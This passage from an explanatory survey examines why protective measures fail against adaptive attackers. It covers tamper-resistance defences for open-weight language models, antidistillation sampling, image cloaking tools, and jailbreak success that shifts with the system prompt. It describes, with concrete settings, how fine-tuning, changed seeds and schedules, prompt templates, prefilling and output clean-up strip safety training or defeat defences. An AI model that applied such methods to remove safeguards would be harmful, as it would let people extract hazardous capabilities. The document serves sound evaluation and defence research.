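The templates overlap, and Zloczower and colleagues list one defence, AntiDote, under bounded perturbation in one place and simulated attack in another. But their main point doesn't depend on how each defence is classified. Under every template, the developers prepare the model for a limited shift, a short attack or a particular internal structure, and nothing keeps the attacker within those limits after release. This is a reason to expect that protection will eventually fail, but it doesn't show how soon. A defence that made an attack take a thousand times as much training would be valuable even if it eventually failed,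 so it matters how much training is needed to break it.

### TAR and RepNoise

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model to withstand simulated attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from providing knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They first trained the model to turn its internal representations of such material into noise. Then, over 750 rounds, they simulated attacks of up to 64 training steps and adjusted the model's weights so that the attacked copies would still lack the knowledge.

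Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded high prediction error during the simulated attack, but the error rose sharply in the first few steps and stayed low later on. They then switched to rewarding maximum uncertainty in the attacked copy's predictions, which eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the run. Lengthening the simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64 also made the defence hold out for longer in tests, so the protection depended on how many steps the developers gave their proxy attacker.

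The TAR evaluation used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. This benchmark is another proxy, because its questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. Across up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most 500 steps long, the model defended with TAR answered an average of 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly. The undefended model scored 70.5%, guessing gives 25%, and models with four rival defences scored between 61.3% and 66.0% after the same attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three weapons domains.

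Those figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original, as Qi and colleagues quote it, claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps and had been tested against 28 adversaries. Qi and colleagues re-tested the published TAR model and a model defended by RepNoise, which pushes the model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

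The re-tests mostly stayed within the threat models that the developers had set, and most of the changes were small.

| What Qi and colleagues changed | Defence | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (shuffled training data, five runs) | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| Random seed (five runs) | TAR | Two attacks failed and a third reached about 45% accuracy | All three attacks passed 60% in their best run |
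| Trainer (a standard software library) | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | As vulnerable as the undefended model |
| Learning-rate schedule | TAR | The attack failed | The attack consistently recovered most of the accuracy |
| Prompt template, with no further training | TAR, first release | About 25% accuracy | Above 45% |
| Data (100 harmless examples) | RepNoise | Not tested | The model largely went back to answering harmful questions |
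| Data (only material the model was meant to keep) | TAR | Not tested | The attack largely recovered the accuracy |

The original RepNoise tests turned off shuffling of the training data, so every run of the attack gave the same result. An attacker needs no ingenuity to run the attack several times with different random seeds and keep the most harmful model.

Qi and colleagues arrived at the new schedule by studying how TAR works. The first few steps of an attack produced enormous updates, which they suspect damaged the model and so made the attack fail. When they raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then lowered it gradually, the attack went smoothly. The earlier failure looks much like gradient masking in image classifiers, where the attacker's search fails but the weakness remains. The enormous updates also resemble the early explosion that Tamirisa and colleagues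 had tried to avoid with their choice of penalty.

The results from changing the training data cast doubt on the explanation for both defences. If a model had lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on unrelated material shouldn't bring that knowledge back. Qi and colleagues conclude that the information was probably still in the model and that developers should be careful with words such as "unlearning".

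They also criticise the use of an average over 28 adversaries. Twenty of these used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Two used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and LoRA largely broke the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this themselves, but two results out of 28 barely affect an average. The average therefore overstates how well the defence protects against an attacker who can choose LoRA.

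The revised TAR paper confirms two of the problems. Some of the material the model was supposed to forget had contaminated the data it was supposed to keep, which explains why a new prompt template brought out that knowledge. A software library fault had also overridden the random seeds, so Tamirisa and colleagues had unknowingly tested the defence against attacks that used data orders the model had already met in training. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, the new template no longer brought out the knowledge, but Qi and colleagues found that the new model was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

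With the seeds corrected, TAR's results varied widely at 1,000 steps but stayed consistent at 500 against nearly all adversaries. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, so they didn't directly refute the narrower claim about 500 steps. They compare limited claims to the ratings of safes, such as TL-15, which means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. But a burglar has to hurry because someone may come. A person with downloaded weights has no such time limit and can easily keep training past step 500, so a 500-step guarantee doesn't protect the model from them.

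*Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, also reported some of the defence's weaknesses in an appendix. An attack with a higher learning rate defeated RepNoise, and the defence was extremely sensitive to the random seed. At the same learning rate, it withstood three passes through the data with one seed but failed after one pass with another. The main results used a single seed and omitted the stronger attack, so anyone who read only those results would have overestimated the defence.

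### Continuing the same attack

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when a developer avoids these mistakes but the attacker keeps training the model. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). The defences cover every template except the removal of harmful information.

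They then used LoRA to fine-tune each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They trained each model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions and harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they are to the harmful request. They attacked undefended copies the same way for comparison.

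In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The attack didn't always reduce the model's capability. On Llama-2 at the same learning rate, the model defended by Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness, while its capability score rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

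The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because it treats a rise of 0.022 the same as a rise of 0.520. The comparison with undefended models is more informative, and it suggests that long training often wasn't needed to raise harmfulness. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of these defences delayed the attack very little.

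Zloczower and colleagues varied how long the attacker trained at each of three learning rates and kept the data and objective fixed, so the results can't be due to an attack tailored to one defence. They acknowledge using one seed per run, one dataset and one objective. They also adapted SAM-unlearning from a different task, so its results may not reflect how well the original method performs.

### Searching for the attacker's best settings

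Because small changes in settings can reverse a result, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, searched for the settings that most favour the attacker. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of their nine attacks, six were malicious fine-tuning, two used harmless data to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident, and one altered the model's internal representations as it ran.

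Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the setting with the highest StrongREJECT harmfulness score among those where accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without this limit, the search could select a model that had lost much of its general ability. When they maximised harmfulness alone, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

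All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74, meaning that at least one of the nine attacks worked well on each model. Taking the highest of 40 noisy scores probably overestimates the risk slightly, but a real attacker can run the same kind of search. The problem doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. In a smaller search, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples.

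Of the five defended versions, TAR gave the clearest improvement, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the lost accuracy came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. TamperBench doesn't directly test the original claim for TAR, because it measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's best results were for weapons knowledge.

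Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on three models, using each developer's default settings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, yet the average score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. A review that Hossain and colleagues cite found that researchers often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but tests by outside teams support only several hundred.

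If safeguards don't last, anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do without them. As of 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were testing this comprehensively.

### Attacks that need no training

The evidence so far mostly concerns attackers who retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) questions whether they need to. A pretrained model already contains a lot of harmful knowledge, so a jailbreak may be enough to bring it out, but developers of fine-tuning defences assume that the model has to learn harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. The paper reports that safeguarded open-weight models are susceptible to simple, well-known strategies that nobody had tested systematically. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that people who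 run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than they would need to change its weights.

In the first release of TAR, changing the prompt template was enough to recover much of the missing knowledge without further training. But training-free attacks aren't always the strongest. In TamperBench, the attack on internal representations raised harmfulness only mildly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while malicious fine-tuning raised it far more.

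Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their threat model, so a jailbreak doesn't refute their results. But it matters to anyone who takes "tamper-resistant" to mean "safe to publish", because a harmful answer does the same damage however the attacker obtained it.

### Where safeguards have held

The clearest exception in the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues is VAA on Zephyr-7B-β. VAA trains the model to withstand small changes to its weights and puts more weight on the safety examples it handles worst. Harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model was much less useful even before the attack, with a capability score of 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and it ended at 0.378 at the highest learning rate. VAA also held up less well on the other three models. Zloczower and colleagues note that the attack was limited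 to three passes, so they can't tell whether VAA would survive a longer one.

Other attacks succeeded but also reduced the model's capability. When VAA protected Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 at the highest learning rate and then fell to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would gain little from that model. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the self-destruction that CTRAP's developers intended was mild. A test that measured only harmfulness would not have shown this difference in capability loss.

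Defences also do better against weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and to data of which only 2% was harmful, then tuned two defences against it. Once tuned, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 in every configuration. The improvement could matter to a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can limit the steps and inspect the data. It could also protect people who would otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident. It offers little protection against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguard.

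*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports tamper resistance from filtering the data used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. If developers leave hazardous material out, the model never learns it, so a jailbreak or a few steps of fine-tuning cannot bring it back. This avoids the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in TAR, where training on other data restored the knowledge that the developers had tried to remove.

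Developers can't apply filtering to a model they have already trained. An attacker who has the missing material can train the model on it or put it in the prompt, so filtering protects most where that material is hard to find. It also does little about harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages. Hossain and colleagues left models trained on filtered data out of their experiments, so the worst-case scores above 0.74 are not evidence against filtering.

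## What happens when a defence is designed against a stand-in for the attacker's model?

TAR's developers could simulate attacks on the same weights that an attacker would later download. A company that wants to prevent distillation can't do this, because the student model belongs to the attacker. It has to work out which outputs would harm a stand-in model and hope they harm the real student too. People who alter their photographs to confuse face recognition have the same problem, since they can rarely inspect the recognition system.

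### How antidistillation sampling works

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed one way to make a teacher's outputs harder to learn from in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. Antidistillation sampling adjusts these probabilities just before the draw, so that the teacher picks token y with a probability proportional to

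exp[(1/τ) log p(y) + λΔ(y)]

Here p(y) is the teacher's own probability for the token y, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Δ(y) estimates how much training on y would harm a student model. The perturbation strength λ sets how much that estimate counts, and at λ = 0 the teacher generates text as usual.

The estimate comes from a proxy student, a small model that the defender owns. The defender computes g, the direction of weight change that would most quickly make the proxy worse at the task. Training on a token shifts the proxy's weights to make that token more likely. If the shift is partly along g, the training makes the proxy worse at the task.

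Checking the agreement separately for each of the many thousands of possible tokens would be far too slow. But the same number also describes how fast a token's probability rises as the weights move along g. The defence can therefore run the proxy twice, with its weights φ moved a small distance ε each way along g, and compare the results:

Δ(y) = [log p(y; φ + εg) − log p(y; φ − εg)] / 2ε

Two runs of the proxy give Δ for every possible token at once.

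In an invented example with τ = 1, the teacher gives a helpful token a probability of 60% and a harmful one 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the helpful token and 0.7 for the harmful one, the harmful token's weight doubles and its probability rises to 57%. If the teacher had instead given the helpful token 99%, the same adjustment would have raised the harmful one only from 1% to 2%. The defence therefore has the most influence where the teacher's probabilities are more evenly split.

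A larger λ does more damage to students, but it also makes the teacher's answers worse for everyone else. Libon and colleagues restrict their main analysis to values of λ up to 0.107, where the teacher loses up to 20 percentage points but still solves at least 70% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. Near that limit, the defence cuts the student's accuracy by about 40%, to below that of a student that never learned from the teacher. Raising the temperature until the teacher loses the same accuracy barely affects the student, so the defence harms the student in a way that randomness alone doesn't.

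### What the copier can spend and what the interface allows

To describe copiers who do more than the passive one in the original test, Libon and colleagues define an attacker by three elements:

- The **query budget** Q is the total number of calls the copier can make to the teacher.
- The **data budget** D is the number of different prompts the copier has.
- The **interface profile** P describes what the copier can send, what the provider does to the reply before returning it, and what comes back.

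Anything the copier does on their own machines counts as free, because the provider can't limit it.

Earlier work usually treated Q and D as one number, the size of the dataset. But they differ in how hard they are to increase. Writing thousands of good prompts takes effort and skill, whereas repeating an old prompt costs only the price of a call. Providers can limit calls per account, though a copier may find ways around that. Libon and colleagues cite a memorandum in which OpenAI alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent queries through third parties to avoid detection.

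The interface profile covers details a tester might easily leave out. Some providers let the user write the first words of the model's reply (prefilling), some replace the model's reasoning with a summary, and some return token probabilities. These options change over time. DeepSeek's interface offers prefilling, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### One defence, several copiers

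Libon and colleagues kept the original proxy (Qwen2.5-3B), student (Llama-3.2-3B) and 5,231 prompts, which made up 70% of their GSM8K data. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and tried five values of λ.

The first test let the copier clean the teacher's outputs before training on them. A teacher defended in this way often repeats meaningless fragments until it reaches its length limit. Deleting these repetitions takes no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, so it falls within the original threat model. At all five defence strengths, deleting them raised the student's accuracy above that of a student with no distillation. The more strongly perturbed outputs were therefore useful to a copier once cleaned, although the original result had suggested they were harmful.

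Some other forms of clean-up worked better, while others helped little or not at all. When another language model also picked out noisy tokens for deletion, the student lost only about one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost. Removing improbable-looking tokens made the student worse, and throwing away replies with wrong answers helped only slightly.

The copier could also use the same 5,231 calls differently, by skipping some prompts and asking again where the first answer was wrong. This made little difference once the repetitions were gone. Increasing the number of calls helped much more. At the defence's three weakest settings, a student trained with twice as many calls as prompts almost matched one trained on an ordinary teacher.

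Finally, Libon and colleagues let the copier use prefilling to start every reply with the same ordinary word. This added about 5 percentage points to the student's accuracy at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student recovered almost fully at all five strengths. Once the first word is in place, the teacher is more certain about what follows, so the defence changes fewer tokens, as the invented example above illustrates.

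### How many queries should a test allow?

If doubling the number of calls undoes much of the defence, the result depends on which budget the tester picks. Libon and colleagues suggest deriving it from the harm the defence does to ordinary users. Someone who needs a correct answer from a degraded teacher will sometimes have to ask again, and there is no reason to assume that a copier will ask less often than a customer does. The matched-utility budget is therefore

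Q = D × the average number of attempts a legitimate user needs for a correct answer

If users needed 1.5 attempts on average, a copier with 5,231 prompts would get about 7,850 calls. A stronger perturbation makes users retry more, which also raises the copier's budget. Libon and colleagues estimate that, at the higher strengths, this budget restores almost all of the student's accuracy. They interpolated between budgets they had tested rather than running the matched budgets. The number of attempts is also an underestimate, because it leaves out prompts that the teacher failed to solve in 16 tries.

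The matched budget is a sensible minimum for tasks whose answers are easy to check, but it's less clear what the minimum should be for other tasks. Both the customer and the copier need to recognise a wrong answer before they can ask again. The maths benchmark GSM8K comes with an answer key, but a copier who wants to imitate legal advice or essay writing has no key and would need another way to check answers.

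Extra calls also stop helping when the perturbation is very strong, but a defence at that level makes the teacher a poor product. At λ = 0.182, the teacher solved only 67% of the prompts even with 16 attempts at each. Libon and colleagues show that the same defence can look strong or nearly useless depending on small, realistic changes to the copier. They studied one defence on one dataset and did not look for the best possible attack, so their results don't show how well other defences would do.

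### A student that chooses what to learn from

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, give the copier less freedom than this. Their copier can't ask again, change the interface or edit the outputs, and can decide only how much weight each output gets during training. They describe the contest as a game in which the company moves first:

V(ε, ρ) = min over π_rel in Π_ε(π_ref) of [ max over π_eff in Π_ρ(π_rel) of E[v(x, y)] ]

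π_ref is the undefended teacher, π_rel is the defended version that the company releases, and π_eff is the mix of outputs that the student effectively trains on. The value v(x, y) measures how much the student gains from training on output y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and outputs. The set Π_ε(π_ref) contains the released models that stay within a distance ε of the original, because larger changes would cost users too much. Π_ρ(π_rel) contains the training mixes within a distance ρ of what the company released, because the copier can favour some outputs but can't invent new ones. The distance in both cases is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

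The inner maximum is the best the copier can do with a given release. The company picks the release that makes this best result as low as possible. If the release is fixed, the copier's best mix is

π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) · exp(η v(x, y))

The copier multiplies the weight of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's value, and η sets how selective the copier is. At η = 0, every output counts equally, as with the passive student in earlier tests. At η = 0.5, an output whose value is two units higher than another's counts about 2.7 times as much.

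To estimate v, the copier checks whether a training step on an output would also reduce the student's errors on a separate set of problems. This is almost the reverse of the calculation in antidistillation sampling, and Allouah and colleagues show that this sampling method approximates the company's best response in their game. But the copier has an advantage in making the estimate, because it uses the real student and can see what the company released. The company has to use a proxy and commit before it knows who will copy the outputs.

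They tested this on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with the same three models as Libon and colleagues. Besides antidistillation sampling, they tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student, which makes outputs less likely when the teacher is much more confident in them than the proxy is.

| Benchmark and defence | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate outputs |
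|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

Against antidistillation sampling, the adaptive student's accuracy was about 50% higher in relative terms than the passive student's on both benchmarks. The gain was 17 percentage points on GSM8K but only about 4 on MATH, where the results were also noisier. Reweighting made almost no difference when the teacher had no defence, so the gain came from getting around the defence, not from better training in general.

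On GSM8K, the defence lowers the teacher's score by about 5 points. It lowers a passive student's score by 23 points but an adaptive student's by only about 5, so it harms the company's customers about as much as it harms the copier. The ranking of the two defences on GSM8K also reverses under the adaptive test, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and Allouah and colleagues were testing their own proposal against a rival.

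Reweighting appears to do more than remove obviously broken outputs. Allouah and colleagues tested this by discarding outputs that contained characters from an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row. Filtering improved the passive student by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling, but the adaptive student, with no such filter, still did 15.7 points better. This doesn't contradict Libon and colleagues' findings on clean-up, because they removed the repeated passages and kept the useful reasoning around them.

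### Changing the proxy student

Qwen2.5-3B worked reasonably well as the stand-in in these experiments. Calculations on a Qwen model reduced the accuracy of a passive Llama student from 57% to 34%. The assumption about how the student would train was weaker than the choice of stand-in. But a company might choose a less suitable stand-in, so Allouah and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-3B with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B and left the teacher and student unchanged.

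| Proxy student | λ | Teacher accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.052 | 82.13% | 34% | 51.50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.052 | 21.42% | 1.08% | 1.16% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.027 | 81.56% | 39.78% | 51.70% |

With λ at its old strength, the new proxy left the teacher able to solve only 21% of school maths problems. Roughly halving λ restored the teacher's performance. A company would notice a teacher this weak, so the failure is less dangerous than one that stays hidden. But it does mean that nobody can quote a safe value of λ without naming the proxy used with it.

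After retuning, the smaller proxy gave less protection against the passive student, which reached 40% instead of 34%. The two proxies did equally well against the adaptive student, which could choose what to learn from. A developer who compared them only in the passive test would miss this and conclude that the larger one was worth the extra compute. The comparison covers only two proxies from one family and one dataset, so a proxy much closer to the copier's student might still do better.

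Antidistillation sampling worked less well with a different teacher. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) applied it to Gemma-3-12B, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the proxy, and found no strength that gave strong protection without a large loss of quality. At the setting they considered most favourable, 10.4% of outputs contained repetition loops and 19.5% lacked a final answer. They were comparing the method with their own defence and tried only three strengths, so better tuning might have helped.

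### Defences that don't need a proxy student

Since the choice of proxy causes these difficulties, a company might prefer a defence that doesn't use one. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of three simple approaches: paraphrasing the teacher's replies, replacing some of them with wrong answers, and withholding part of the text. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 prompts. The attacker, which Jiang calls naive, asks each question once and trains on the reply without filtering.

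He then divided the score of a student trained on defended outputs by the score of one trained on undefended outputs. A result near 1 means the defence had no effect. Across nine defences and three benchmarks, 26 of the 27 ratios lay between 0.93 and 1.03. Even the heaviest paraphrasing left the student's maths score slightly higher than before.

The exception was removing the teacher's reasoning and returning only the final answer. The student's accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. But the teacher's own accuracy on the same problems fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, and the student's ability to write code didn't decline.

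A naive attacker is good enough for a negative result like this one, because a defence that doesn't stop someone who uses the outputs as they arrive won't stop someone who cleans them first. However, Jiang's ratios don't account for how well the student did before training, and it was already a capable model. If it had little to gain from this teacher, the ratio would be close to 1 whatever the defence did. The low maths score also overstates the protection, because a copier who saw that training had made the student worse would keep the original model. Jiang notes that the teacher and student came from the same family of models, which may make copying easier than usual.

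The harm to ordinary users can be just as hard to see. Allouah and colleagues examined a defence by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues that rewrites the teacher's reasoning. Its developers reported that it reduced a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose slightly, from 88.8% to 91.6%. But in the training data they published, the median length of the reasoning fell from 240 words to 2. Teacher accuracy is itself a proxy for usefulness, and a bare answer scores the same as a full explanation.

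### Changing the style instead of the content

Ngo and Chattopadhyay also avoid a proxy student, but they try to keep the reasoning intact. They build on evidence that students learn a lot from the style of a teacher's reasoning, so they disrupt the style. For 200 problems, they collected an ordinary answer and an answer in a chosen style, and averaged the difference between the model's internal activations in the two cases. This average gives a direction v̂, which they scale to length 1. While the teacher writes, the defence adds the direction to its activations x:

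x′ = x + α‖x‖v̂

The factor ‖x‖, the size of the activation, keeps the push in proportion as activations grow, and α sets its strength.

The defence switches among four styles so that the copier has no consistent pattern to learn from: thinking aloud informally, starting with an unrelated problem, following a wrong path before correcting it, and using dense jargon. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 9% to just over 11% for three of the four students and by 6–7% for the strongest. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

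Ngo and Chattopadhyay then attacked their own defence. A paraphrasing model that mainly swaps words and reorders sentences didn't restore the students' accuracy. For a stronger attack, they asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to rewrite the outputs plainly and omit irrelevant material, without telling it about the four styles or letting it recompute anything. The rewritten outputs were easy to learn from again. The three more disruptive styles even became more useful to students than before rewriting, apparently because they were longer and more detailed.

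This attack needs a rewriting model about as large as the teacher, which had 12 billion parameters in this experiment. A copier who already has such a model has less reason to steal from a teacher of the same size. But making a solution clearer is easier than finding it, so someone copying a much stronger teacher might be able to use a rewriting model weaker than the teacher, though the experiment didn't test this.

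The defence also depends on a different stand-in, a detector that Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the company has. The defence changes only the replies to users the detector flags as copiers. Altering part of the training data clearly affected the students only when it covered at least 75% of the replies. At 50% or below, the students did about as well as with no defence. The defence would therefore barely affect a copier who spreads queries over several accounts and gets half of them past the detector.

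Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge both problems and claim only that the defence is a low-cost deterrent that makes copying and cleaning more expensive. The results support this claim for copiers who change the text little, provided the company can recognise most of their queries.

### Images that have to keep working after publication

Artists and people who post photographs use the same approach to protect images. They make small changes that people hardly notice but that should disrupt a model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey these methods and describe their common goal with three conditions:

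x̃ = T(x), d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, F(g(x̃)) ≠ y

The owner applies a change T to the image x, and the result x̃ has to stay within a small visual distance ε of the original. F is the unwanted system, such as a face recogniser, and y is the output its operator wants. g is any processing the operator does before running F, such as compressing or restoring the image. As with open-weight models, the attacker (here the operator) moves last, because the owner has to choose T before publication, while the operator can keep the image for years and change g and F at any time.

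Fawkes and LowKey, for example, alter a person's photographs so that a face recognition system treats them as similar to photographs of someone else. Both compute the changes on several substitute models, because users can't inspect the commercial systems. If a company builds its database from the altered photographs, its system should fail to match a later, unaltered picture of the same person.

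*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways for the company to defeat the protection. It can wait for a better recognition model and run it on the photographs it already has, without needing to know that anyone altered them. It can also download the protection tool, alter many photographs of its own and train a recogniser to identify people despite the changes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that both approaches defeated Fawkes and LowKey, and that a company with access to the tools could also detect altered photographs.

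They argue that this differs from an ordinary arms race, in which each side can respond to the other. An improved version of Fawkes can protect new photographs, but it can't change those a company has already collected. As an invented example, suppose a photograph has a 90% chance of fooling each new generation of recognition models, independently of the others. It has only about a 35% chance of fooling all of the next ten, and the company needs just one model that isn't fooled.

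Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about the approach as a whole. They argue that models have remained sensitive to tiny changes through a decade of new designs, so protective changes should remain possible with later systems. This is probably right, but it doesn't help with images that are already public. Even if someone can find a change that fools each new model, a published image needs a single change that fools every later one.

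### Protecting an artist's style

Tools for artists have a similar weakness. Glaze makes small changes to an artwork so that an image generator trained on it will learn a different style from the artist's. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested Glaze and two other protections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. Before training a generator, they weakened the protective changes with low-effort methods, including ordinary software for enlarging images. People who compared the resulting pictures judged that imitation often worked about as well as with unprotected art. Glaze also gave less protection when Hönig and colleagues used a different training procedure from the one in its developers' tests.

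*LightShed* (2025) describes a more targeted attack, which trains a model to recognise the protective pattern and subtract it. The training data were pairs of protected and unprotected images, made by running the public protection tools on the researchers' own images. The model was highly accurate at detecting images altered by Nightshade, a related tool meant to teach generators false associations between words and pictures, and it also worked on other tools. A protection tool has to be public for many artists to use it, but this also lets an attacker produce as much training data as they need.

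The survey by Zhang and colleagues offers a way to see these gaps before someone exploits them. It compares protections on three axes:

- **Access** is what the developers knew about the system they wanted to disrupt. A test against a system they couldn't inspect is the most demanding, because the owner of an image will usually be in that position.
- **Manipulations survived** ranges from no processing, through routine compression and resizing, to deliberate attempts to remove the protection.
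- **Maturity of evidence** ranges from laboratory tests, through tests on outside services or with human users, to long-term use.

Zhang and colleagues rate Glaze and Nightshade highly on access but class both as non-adaptive. The high access rating reflects that their developers designed them to work on models they couldn't inspect. Most of the fifteen protections against image generators in the survey get the same two ratings, and Zhang and colleagues write that claims most often fail when an informed opponent tries to remove the signal. So these methods usually address the problem of an unknown model but are tested much less against an opponent who processes the image first.

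The ratings share common axes but are less comparable than they look. For face-recognition tools, the maturity column mostly records where the tool runs, such as on the user's device before an upload, which is little indication of how good the evidence is. Anyone comparing Fawkes with Glaze would still need to go back to the original tests.

### What the developers of these tools reply

Glaze's developers say on their website that a future algorithm may overcome its protection and leave previously protected art vulnerable. They present the tool as a first step while artists wait for legal protection. After Hönig and colleagues told them about the enlarging attack, they released an update intended to resist it. Nightshade's developers say its purpose is to make training on unlicensed images more expensive, so that paying artists becomes a realistic alternative.

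These aims are reasonable, and breaking a tool in a laboratory doesn't refute them. But claims about an attacker's costs need evidence of what the attacker would have to spend. Enlarging an image with standard software is cheap, and a company that trains on millions of images can spread the expense of a removal tool over all of them. The protection may still stop individuals who copy one artist's work with default settings and give up if the results are poor.

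The value of temporary protection also depends on what it protects. An artist gains something from two years in which imitation is harder, even if it becomes easy afterwards. A person who posted altered photographs to stay out of a face database may gain much less, because a company that kept the photographs can identify the person as soon as it has a model that works on them.

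## How does deployment differ from the test when the attack stays the same?

A company that builds a tutoring service on someone else's language model writes its own system prompt, sets how random the replies are and may run a compressed copy to save money. Its users therefore get a slightly different system from the one the model's developer tested. If an old attack works more often on this system, without any change by the attacker, the increase is a configuration gap.

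Most experiments on this gap test refusal training and use a judge model in both configurations, so they measure changes in the judge's verdicts rather than in actual harm.

### Changing only the system prompt

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and three jailbreak methods. PAIR and AutoDAN were also used in the CHASE experiments. The third method, LAA, uses the model's probabilities for possible next tokens to search for text that makes it comply.

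For each model, the researchers prepared attacks for 50 harmful requests in the default condition, then sent the same attacks to the model under five other system prompts. Each prompt described a person with one of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The prompts had nothing to do with safety, and without a jailbreak none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of them.

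The first number in each cell below is the attack's success rate over the 50 requests in the default condition. The brackets show the lowest and highest rates under the five personality prompts.

| Model | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% (0–8%) | 2% (10–58%) | 16% (16–18%) |
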